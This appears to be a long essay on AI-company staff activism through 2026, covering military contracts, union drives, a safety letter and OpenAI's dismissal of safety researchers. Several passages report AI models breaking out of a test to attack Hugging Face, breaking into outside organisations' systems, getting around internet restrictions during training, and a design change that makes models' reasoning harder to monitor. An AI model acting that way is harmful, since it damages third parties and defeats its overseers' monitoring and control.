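Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributed the success to a strong shared culture and to bargaining power, which he defined as the ability to inflict losses on the other side and withstand one's own. AI specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, so those who resigned could expect another good job, while Google would struggle to replace them. Google also relied on the public using its products, which made it more sensitive to bad publicity than Palantir, a data company with a few large clients.

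Staff were also willing to leave. Belfield cited a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. But staff had no union, and confidentiality agreements limited what they could say in public.

He also described the dispute as a game with three players: the government, managers and staff. Each could block a change. Most leading American AI companies were not developing autonomous weapons in 2018, and that could change only if all three agreed. He thought the government and managers had assumed that they were the only players.

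Belfield expected some of these advantages to last but gave reasons why others might not. Universities were training more specialists, and companies might move from research to routine implementation, which needs less skill. Workers might also agree on less as their numbers grew and they no longer all attended the same small conferences. During a 2018 campaign against a censored search engine for China, two Google employees had already complained that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

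His explanation fits Maven well, but he chose prominent campaigns and did not systematically compare them with campaigns that failed. The best support for his explanation is what happened when the conditions changed.

### Project Nimbus and the end of the pledge

Google began to rebuild its military business long before it dropped the pledge. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The principles did not forbid such work, since they covered only certain uses of AI.

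The next large protest was against Project Nimbus, a contract that Google and Amazon won in 2021 to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) puts its value at $1.2 billion. In April 2024 employees occupied Google offices in New York and California, and police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day and about 20 more within a week. Pichai told staff that the office was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

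Google said that everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruptive activity, though some of them denied this. It also said that Nimbus was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. A sit-in disrupts an office far more than a petition does, so the dismissals do not prove that Google would have punished people for signing a letter. They still probably made other employees more cautious.

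The dismissals also spread news of Nimbus. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London who worked on electricity grids, first heard of the project because of them, according to HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. London had no staff movement at the time, and she later helped to organise one.

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, explained that several companies now had advanced models and that US technology firms had a duty to help the country defend itself, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*. In 2019 he had said that AI researchers should "vote with their feet" if they disliked a company's decisions. Google could drop the pledge without anyone else's agreement because it was a voluntary policy.

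Microsoft employees had some success in 2025. In August the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. Staff had already protested for months, and Microsoft had fired several of them. In September it stopped supplying some services to the unit because it had found evidence supporting parts of the report. The protesters had kept attention on the issue, but the newspaper provided evidence that a customer might be breaking Microsoft's own terms, which is much harder for managers to dismiss than a moral objection.

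### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, not his staff, made the most consequential refusal. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Two months later the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". The company says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

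At the end of February 2026, after talks failed, President Trump ordered government departments to stop using Claude. On 4 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August a federal judge in California struck one down and found that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that someone might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority took this to include a developer that builds restrictions into its own model. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted Anthropic's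 "noble intentions" but thought its motives irrelevant.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, noting that the full court had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

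The designation made it riskier for other companies to grant their own staff's demand, because a chief executive who refused the Pentagon could now lose defence contractors as customers as well as the contract itself. Anthropic still listed its shares in November, so a company with many other customers can evidently survive the penalty.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

While Anthropic was still negotiating, employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Hundreds of people from Google and dozens from OpenAI signed it. They asked their leaders to put aside their rivalry and refuse the two uses Anthropic had refused. They argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against one another, which could work only if employees did not know where people at other companies stood.

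This was an attempt to create common knowledge across an industry, which was necessary because the Pentagon needed only one willing supplier. If there were six possible suppliers, and staff at each had an independent 50 per cent chance of persuading their leaders to refuse, the chance that all six would refuse would be less than 2 per cent. Even if staff at each had a 90 per cent chance, the Pentagon would find a supplier almost half the time.

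Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. Its researchers objected, some users joined the QuitGPT boycott, and its head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, later resigned. Sam Altman apologised for a deal he called "opportunistic and sloppy". In early March he announced additions to the contract that barred intentional use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the systems unless the contract was changed again.

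The amendment is better evidence of constraint than the apology, because OpenAI had to negotiate it with a customer that had just punished a competitor. The amendment came within days of the backlash, and Altman admitted that he had rushed the original announcement. Staff and customers had objected at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. OpenAI kept the contract, and critics pointed out that the word "intentional" could leave room for surveillance as a by-product of something else.

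### Google's classified agreement

In late April Google was close to letting the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. On 27 April more than 560 employees sent Pichai a letter demanding that Google reject all classified work, because such uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". This demand went further than Anthropic's two exceptions.

DeepMind staff organised the letter. About two-fifths of the signatories worked in the AI division and a similar share in the cloud business. More than 18 were principals, directors or vice-presidents, and about two-thirds gave their names, The Irish Times reported. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, had written publicly in February that mass surveillance violates the US constitution. One organiser claimed "almost total consensus" in DeepMind against the work, but protest organisers tend to hear mostly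 from people who agree with them.

Google signed the agreement that week, allowing the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", as Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. Google said it would help with tasks including logistics, cybersecurity and vehicle maintenance. It also said it still supported the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", according to Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google’s Pentagon AI Deal*. Critics thought the agreement contained few limits that Google could enforce.

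The letter eventually had more than 600 signatures, from about 0.3 per cent of Alphabet's roughly 190,000 employees. The 3,000 who signed in April 2018 were about 3.5 per cent of 85,000 employees. After 2018 executives may have expected thousands of signatures, so on Lohmann's theory the smaller number could have reassured them. But people who signed in 2026 had seen colleagues dismissed two years earlier, so each signature was probably stronger evidence of commitment than in 2018.

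### The union drive at DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff then sought union recognition, which Google's employees had lacked in 2018. In early May the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98 per cent of its members at DeepMind had voted to request it. The CWU and another union, Unite, asked to represent at least 1,000 people in the London office. Only CWU members could vote, so the percentage is almost no guide to how other employees felt.

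The staff wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the pledge it had dropped in 2025. They also asked for an independent ethics body and the right to refuse work on moral grounds. Some discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini. Earlier petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, had produced only "non-answers" from executives, one employee told The National.

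On 19 May management refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, a state-funded conciliation service. This opened a period of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to impose recognition.

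In November the unions applied for a ballot, which had still not taken place on 1 December. On that date, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) estimated that the ballot would cover about 1,200 staff. The unions need more votes in favour than against, so if half the staff voted, 301 votes in favour would be enough.

A recent ballot at another British technology employer is a reason for caution. In November staff at the video-game developer Rockstar rejected union recognition by 75.3 to 24.7 per cent on a turnout of 93.2 per cent, although organisers had hundreds of supporters, according to Pooran's *GTA developer Rockstar’s UK staff vote against union recognition deal*. Rockstar's staff were not voting about weapons, however, and had just released an extremely successful game.

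DeepMind's organisers have some advantages. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new law gives unions a right to enter workplaces, and that Google will let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices. Liguori also drew attention to the campaign by resigning publicly in October. Steinhorn reports that she revealed that DeepMind's contracts barred researchers for life from disparaging the company, and that DeepMind is now looking to amend them. This account relies mainly on Liguori and union supporters, but if DeepMind does amend the contracts, her resignation will have made later criticism safer.

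Winning the ballot would not settle the dispute over military work. British law gives a union recognised in this way the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Management argues that it need not discuss contracts or technologies, and the law does not require it to, though it can choose to.

A strike over weapons would also be legally risky. In 1977 the Court of Appeal stopped a union from blocking the BBC's broadcast of a football final to South Africa, because a protest against apartheid was not a dispute about the members' employment. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested the union could have asked for a contract term allowing members to refuse such work, then gone on strike if the BBC said no. Later judges doubted this would always succeed. The demand for a right of moral refusal therefore looks more useful than the demand to end military contracts, since it concerns employees'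 own duties.

### Did staff constrain Google?

The evidence that staff constrained Google over Maven is strong. They wrote down their demands before Google made its decision. Internal emails that journalists later obtained showed that executives had expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year, so Google was not already planning to leave. Greene reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Outside academics also protested and the press coverage was hostile, but most of that attention followed from the employees' campaign.

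Google only partly met the demand. It finished the contract instead of cancelling it, and pledged less than a ban on all "warfare technology". The pledge lasted six years and eight months, longer than many corporate promises, but ended just as military customers began to want Google's most capable models.

In a 2026 letter, staff asked Google to refuse classified work, but within days Google agreed to do it. Google made no concession on the contract afterwards and had shown no sign of reversing its decision by December. The letter arrived when talks were nearly complete, so executives would have had to withdraw from terms they had largely settled. They said publicly that they opposed mass surveillance, perhaps because they feared staff or perhaps to reassure customers. They may also have quietly turned down other military projects to avoid trouble. Outsiders can't tell without internal documents.

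### Why 2018 and 2026 ended differently

| | Maven, 2018 | Classified agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value | $9 million, according to what Google told staff; executives hoped for far more | Up to $200 million under a Pentagon award of July 2025 |
| Labour market | Very few AI specialists, and fast hiring across the industry | Years of layoffs in technology, but top AI researchers still scarce |
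| Rivals ready to take the work | Some | At least five had accepted similar terms |
| Government pressure | No formal penalty for leaving | Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk |
| Management's tolerance of dissent | Open debates on Maven, and no known dismissals over the letter | About 50 dismissals in 2024, and petitions that staff say executives ignored |

Alphabet could have afforded to lose either the $9 million contract in 2018 or the $200 million contract in 2025, since its annual revenue was more than $130 billion in 2018 and about $400 billion in 2025. In both years executives were mainly deciding whether to have a future as a military supplier, so the difference in contract value matters less than it seems. It does affect how many resignations would outweigh the contract. If each departure costs $2 million, the figure used earlier to illustrate replacement cost, five resignations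 would have cost more than the $9 million contract was worth, while it would have taken 100 to match the $200 million contract.

The labour market changed less for DeepMind than for the rest of Google. Google employees told Nolan that cost-cutting, layoffs and spending on AI had weakened their position since 2018. According to Steinhorn's sources, DeepMind has not laid anyone off for years and worries about losing researchers. But researchers who object to military work now have fewer places to go. In 2018 they could move to several other leading laboratories, but by May 2026 most of the obvious alternatives, though not Anthropic, had signed similar agreements.

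Government pressure probably made the largest difference. In the three-player game, Belfield assumed that managers could refuse the government without much risk. Once the Pentagon had punished Anthropic, Google's executives had to weigh a known penalty against an uncertain threat from a few hundred employees, none of whom had promised in the letter to resign. Other suppliers' willingness to take the work added to the pressure, because a refusal would have hurt Google a good deal and the Pentagon very little. Managers may have become less tolerant of dissent partly because of these changes, since a company that fears its staff less can be stricter with them.

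This comparison cannot prove which cause mattered most, because all of them changed between 2018 and 2026. OpenAI's amendment is a partial test, since the company faced the same government and competitors but obtained some limits after a backlash. Staff pressure could therefore still affect a contract's terms in 2026, even where it could not stop a company from signing.

### Who should decide how armed forces use AI

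The main objection to these campaigns is that elected governments, not Google's engineers, should decide on defence. A few thousand well-paid specialists, many of them living in other countries, do not represent the public. If they can veto a lawful programme, they take the decision away from people whom voters can remove. Armed forces also need to know that software will work when they use it. The appeals court's majority relied on a similar point when it held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the contract allowed.

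Staff reply that they are deciding only what they will build. A government can hire other people, as the Pentagon did after Google left Maven. Democracies generally let citizens choose their employer, and many have excused conscripts who object to fighting. Staff also doubt that limiting AI to "lawful" uses is sufficient, because legislators have not yet written rules for many uses and voters cannot judge classified ones. Few of Google's employees can vote in Israel, whose government is the customer for Nimbus.

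The objection is strong against a supplier that signs a contract and then disables the product during an operation, but much weaker against a company that refuses to sign or an engineer who asks for different work. Campaigns for a company-wide ban fall in between, because a ban would also bind colleagues who would be glad to help the armed forces. An individual right to refuse such work avoids that problem, but if enough people used it, managers might still have to drop the project.

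Staff who appeal to democracy also have to accept that their methods could stop a company from supplying a country that is defending itself against invasion. A government that punishes a company for its opinions, as the California judge found the Pentagon had done, weakens its claim that voters and courts provide enough restraint.

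## Disputes inside AI firms in 2026 over safety, politics and monitoring of staff

Refusing a military contract costs a company revenue and may anger a powerful customer. In 2026, staff at AI companies also made demands that were much cheaper to meet. The cheapest concerned the political donations of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who would save $25 million by agreeing to it.

### The Brockman donation

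The Brockmans had given the super PAC Leading the Future $25 million, and the fund was expecting another $25 million from them. Brockman called the gift personal, but OpenAI employees criticised it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, according to Stan.

At a meeting in May with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, employees asked the company to clarify its links with the fund. Staff had also objected to OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

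On 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a public statement for staff, Lovely reports. In it OpenAI distanced itself from the fund and said it had never donated to a super PAC. Employees were pleased, and Shantanu Jain, a researcher, said they could now show the post to congressional staff.

Ten days later Brockman told employees on Slack that he had no plans to give more. He wrote that he felt "terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company" and had seen it distract people there. He never announced the decision publicly, and outsiders learned of it on 30 September, when the New York Times published the message.

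The message is the best evidence that staff influenced him, because in it he called their distraction a problem. But he was writing to those staff, so he had a reason to credit them and leave out other motives. He had already said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the fund's spending, and the second payment was overdue before the meeting with Lehane.

Politicians were putting pressure on OpenAI too. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* quotes Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, who said congressional offices routinely described the super PAC's wishes as OpenAI's. That would have been awkward for a company that wanted to support stricter laws than the super PAC did. In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements.

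Some employees also gave money to oppose their president. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven of them gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that. The donations became public in July, a month after Brockman's message, so the publicity cannot have prompted his decision. The $25 million that Brockman withheld was more than 100 times what the seven had given. By the end of June, Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 and Leading the Future $75.8 million.

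Staff very probably constrained OpenAI over the June statement, since they had asked for it only weeks before. They probably also contributed to Brockman's decision, but the word "forced" in Lovely's headline is too strong. Brockman's own doubts and the political damage also gave him reasons to back out, and he lost nothing by doing so.

The statement may also have left out things staff wanted to know. Transformer found that Lehane had advised on setting up the fund, and that the head of the fund's sister organisation, Build American AI, had named OpenAI as one of his four funders. OpenAI and the fund both denied that the company had paid for anything. A change in OpenAI's lobbying is easier to verify. After the staff complaints, the company dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill and endorsed a much stronger one. Critics outside the company had also attacked the first bill, so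 the change cannot be credited to staff alone.

### Who signed Pacing the Frontier

The second dispute concerned how fast companies should develop AI. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier", a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signature list from that day, lists 1,134 signatories, some of them anonymous, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Within about two weeks the total reached 1,376.

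The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down. Deseret News (2026) described the request as slowing development until humans could be sure of controlling the models, which goes well beyond the text. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

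The signatories' comments show how much they disagreed. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, thought there was nothing to lose from slowing down collectively. His colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, feared that badly planned pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one.

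### Why the letter is weak evidence of constraint

The letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

This letter's demand was addressed to Washington, so Amodei and Altman could satisfy it without changing what they were doing. Both companies had already taken a similar position. Anthropic had called in June for a verifiable way to pause, and Altman said he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected: "It is their company. They could just stop."

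The signatories answer that a company that stops alone loses ground to less careful competitors, so only an agreement that binds everyone would help. That is a reasonable argument for the letter, but it also confirms that they were not yet trying to make their own employers do anything.

Executives' approval also makes each signature weaker evidence of commitment, because an Anthropic employee took little risk by signing alongside her chief executive. Meta's 62 signatories may have shown more commitment. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the same day that Meta's chief scientist signed.

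Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (24 per cent) stayed anonymous, including many at Anthropic and OpenAI. Those at the two firms are unlikely to have feared punishment for agreeing with their employers. Some may have worried about online abuse, future jobs or the immigration authorities, or expected their leaders to change position.

The letter probably did more to create common knowledge than to constrain anyone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed it to create that knowledge. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination would become possible once people at every laboratory, and in China, could see that the others also wanted to slow down. A later campaign could build on that knowledge by demanding that the companies give something up.

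### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, signed the July letter under his own name. On 8 September he resigned and posted that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Obsolete reports that his message had more than 100 million views on X in a day, far more attention than he had received as one signatory among hundreds. A person gives up much more by resigning than by signing a letter that the employer endorses, so readers had more reason to believe he meant it.

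Coxon's colleagues already knew what he said in his post. "Jacob took the group chat public," one of them wrote, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Researchers had feared that outsiders would think them alarmist, but they knew that many of their colleagues were worried, so pluralistic ignorance inside the laboratories cannot have been the main obstacle to speaking publicly. Within days of the post, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke out under their own names. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

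Some employees urged executives to pause development until they had better safeguards. On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments.

Leaders responded quickly with statements and promises. Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

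Coxon's post probably affected the timing of these statements. It is less likely to have changed Amodei and Altman's views, since both had warned about AI for years. Amodei could also have drafted much of his long essay, with its detailed proposals, before Coxon resigned.

### What the companies did about the pace

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it suspended other training and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate external tools. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer.

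The security incidents explain these pauses better than staff pressure does. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. The September pause came after an agent got around internet restrictions during training. Each pause covered the kind of work that had become dangerous, and OpenAI linked resuming the work to better safeguards. The August pauses also came before Coxon resigned, when the only large staff campaign was a letter that did not ask any company to stop.

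Staff may still have had some influence. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed researchers as well as executives, and executives may have paused for longer because they knew their researchers were watching. Separating the effect of staff pressure from that of the attack would require evidence from a company whose staff protested but whose models had caused no incident, or minutes of the meetings where executives decided on the pause.

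The promise of outside evaluators is easier to check, though neither company had set a public deadline that staff could hold it to. On 9 October, four weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI said it was still finalising contracts and would announce details "in the coming weeks", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. At Anthropic, METR's study of the company's internal data came closest to embedded evaluation. It gave outsiders real access, but it covered only one question and fell far short of a continuing presence. There is no clear public evidence that either company had fully kept the promise by December.

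Progress does not seem to have slowed much either. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for rapid progress, basing this partly on models it expected to build. It would have had less reason to expect them if it had decided to slow down by itself. But Amodei had mainly called for companies to slow down together, so he did not break a promise by continuing.

### Meta's recording of its own staff

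In April 2026 Meta began installing software on US employees' work computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and occasionally capture the screen. Meta wanted to train AI agents on the recordings so that they could use computers as people do. In May some employees left leaflets around its US offices asking colleagues to sign a petition against the software.

Meta refused at first. It said its models needed real examples of how people use computers, it had safeguards for sensitive material, and it would not use the data to judge anyone's performance. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had told staff that they could not opt out on a company laptop. Meta had already given the assurance about performance when it introduced the programme, before the petition, so it is not evidence that employee sentiment constrained the company, though it may have calmed some people.

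The petition's unusually clear demand should have helped it, as should the fact that the people affected could easily recognise one another. But Meta was also preparing to lay off about a tenth of its workforce, which gave employees good reason not to draw attention to themselves. An employer that is already cutting jobs also loses little if a few more people resign in protest. The recordings could further reduce the cost of replacing staff by helping AI agents learn their tasks, so in Emerson's terms Meta was using its employees to develop another source of the labour they supplied.

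A few of Meta's AI researchers, on enormous pay packages, could probably have put pressure on executives by threatening to leave, but they had less to fear from automation than administrators did. Meta's employees also could not hope for the board to overrule Zuckerberg, because he held voting control. Anthropic and OpenAI have a much larger share of staff who are expensive to replace. Even there, executives would be more willing to exempt individual researchers from a programme they considered necessary than to abandon it.

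### OpenAI's October dismissals

Researchers who are hard to replace can still be dismissed. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked on keeping AI models' reasoning visible to humans. Korbak had also been the main technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Wang had helped with Pacing the Frontier.

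Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act, and researchers read these for signs of misbehaviour. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, a recent design change lets OpenAI's models do more computation before writing each piece of text. This seems to make them more capable, but possibly harder to monitor. The three had warned about this.

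OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information. Each of them described a different explanation from the company:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
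| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting; she had asked to lose it, and she reported opening a sensitive email by mistake within minutes |

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. In September, after an article appeared about the design of Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, the company began looking for a leak. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their messages on Signal, an encrypted chat service. OpenAI suspected them of passing details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. The three denied breaking any rules.

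On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise on outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, protect open discussion with other safety researchers, and set clear rules on what staff could say to outside organisations. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they feared the company's statements about them had discouraged others from speaking.

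OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but it did not say what the breach was. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that a research leader told staff the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations, and points out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it.

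The public evidence does not show who is right. A company may have good reasons to keep a personnel investigation private, but a company that was punishing critics would also want to keep quiet. Both accounts could be partly true, if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone less troublesome. The best test would be records of how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rule.

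Remaining staff must decide what to do without that evidence. If OpenAI had dismissed someone for a named breach of a clear rule, others could have protected themselves by following that rule. When nobody outside knows what the company forbids, a cautious employee may also avoid conversations that it allows. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Wang's warning that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". California's SB 53 would probably not help an employee who took her concerns to METR, because the law protects disclosures only to certain authorities and managers, and METR is not one of them.

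### Quitting or staying

These events intensified an old argument among researchers who think their employer is being reckless. Coxon showed that one person who leaves can reach a huge audience. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety systems team, also resigned in late September and criticised the company's "unimpeded optimism" in The Atlantic. Former employees no longer need their manager's goodwill, although confidentiality agreements may still bind them.

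The case for staying is that a researcher inside the company can object to a decision before it takes effect. When Mishkin announced the coalition, she asked workers considering leaving to think about how they could use their leverage if they stayed. Resignations also remove critics, as Hirschman warned. An outside evaluator might then struggle to find anyone willing to explain what went wrong.

A researcher who runs an important safety test may do more good by staying, at least while executives listen to her. Someone whose warnings managers have repeatedly ignored loses less influence by leaving. Most resignations attract very little attention, so a researcher who leaves is unlikely to reach as large an audience as Coxon did. She can also say privately that she will resign unless a specific condition is met, then speak publicly if she resigns.

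Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, recommends that people who want to resign or blow the whistle first get advice from Psst, a non-profit that helps technology workers. He warns that companies check how often each employee opened a document that later leaked. They may also suspect anyone who complained about the same matter internally, even though laws and company policies often encourage employees to do that first.

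### Scott Alexander's case for unions

For those who stay, Alexander proposes unions or looser organisations that use the same methods. His main argument is that leading AI researchers are scarce. An ordinary employer can replace strikers from a large pool of applicants, but he thinks these researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are nearly irreplaceable. If a dozen of them threatened to walk out, the company would want to negotiate, regardless of the law.

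US labour law also gives them some protection. It covers "concerted activity", in which two or more workers act together over their working conditions, with or without a recognised union. In 1962 the Supreme Court upheld an order to reinstate seven non-union workers whose employer had dismissed them for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop. A petition like the one at Meta fits this law well. Alexander argues that many safety demands also concern working conditions, including protection for whistleblowers, the staffing of safety teams and the automation of researchers' own jobs. He expects the automation issue to attract colleagues who do not worry about human extinction.

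His most original argument is that staff could coordinate restraint across companies. The Irish Times reported that AI companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to slow down. Alexander points out that deals between unions face less legal scrutiny than deals between companies. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to adopt a design that makes models harder to monitor, because they expect Anthropic to do so first. Organised staff at each company could promise to strike if their own employer adopted it, so neither company would need to fear that the other would get ahead.

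Alexander concedes several legal limits:

- Workers who strike over a safety issue unrelated to working conditions lose their protection against dismissal. He doubts that a court would count the destruction of the world as a workplace issue.
- A company may replace strikers during a strike and keep the replacements afterwards.
- A union that wins a majority vote can make the company bargain, but it faces closer scrutiny if it pursues causes beyond the workplace. He does not expect AI staff to take this route.
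- The cross-company strike pact may be on the border of legality, particularly if it looks like a disguised deal between Altman and Amodei.

Antitrust law may be a more serious problem than Alexander suggests. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a union can lose its exemption from antitrust law if it conspires with some employers to harm their competitors. Executives who would welcome a slowdown would therefore have to avoid helping their staff arrange it. The pact would also leave out Meta and the Chinese laboratories, as Alexander accepts, so executives could still say that someone else would build the design first.

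### How far scarcity protects staff

In October, OpenAI dismissed three well-known researchers at once, although it must have expected national news coverage. This weakens the argument that scarcity gives safety researchers leverage. They are scarce, but losing them may delay a product less than losing the people who train the models. A safety union would therefore need members from other teams, many of whom may care more about pay or finishing the next model. Wang guessed that 8 to 10 per cent of staff at the leading laboratories had signed Pacing the Frontier. If she was right, support for a strike is probably much lower, because striking is a far bigger commitment than signing.

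Alexander thinks a union could make OpenAI more careful about dismissing people under false pretences. The looser organisation he expects might do that through publicity, but it would lack some of the protection most relevant to this case. The usual protection is a contract that forbids dismissal without just cause, and normally only a union with bargaining rights can get one. Workers with a recognised union can also ask for a representative at an interview that may lead to discipline, which could have helped the three when OpenAI asked for their phones. The National Labor Relations Board has denied that right to workers without a union since 2004.

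US labour law also excludes supervisors and managers. The researchers who would be hardest to replace often lead teams, so they may have the most leverage and the least legal protection. Alexander could reply that they don't need the law, which is plausible for a modest demand. If a dozen researchers would each cost $20 million to replace, an invented figure at the lower end of his range, losing them all would cost the company $240 million. It would probably agree to hire outside evaluators to avoid that loss, but it would let all twelve leave rather than give up a new model design that it expected to earn billions.
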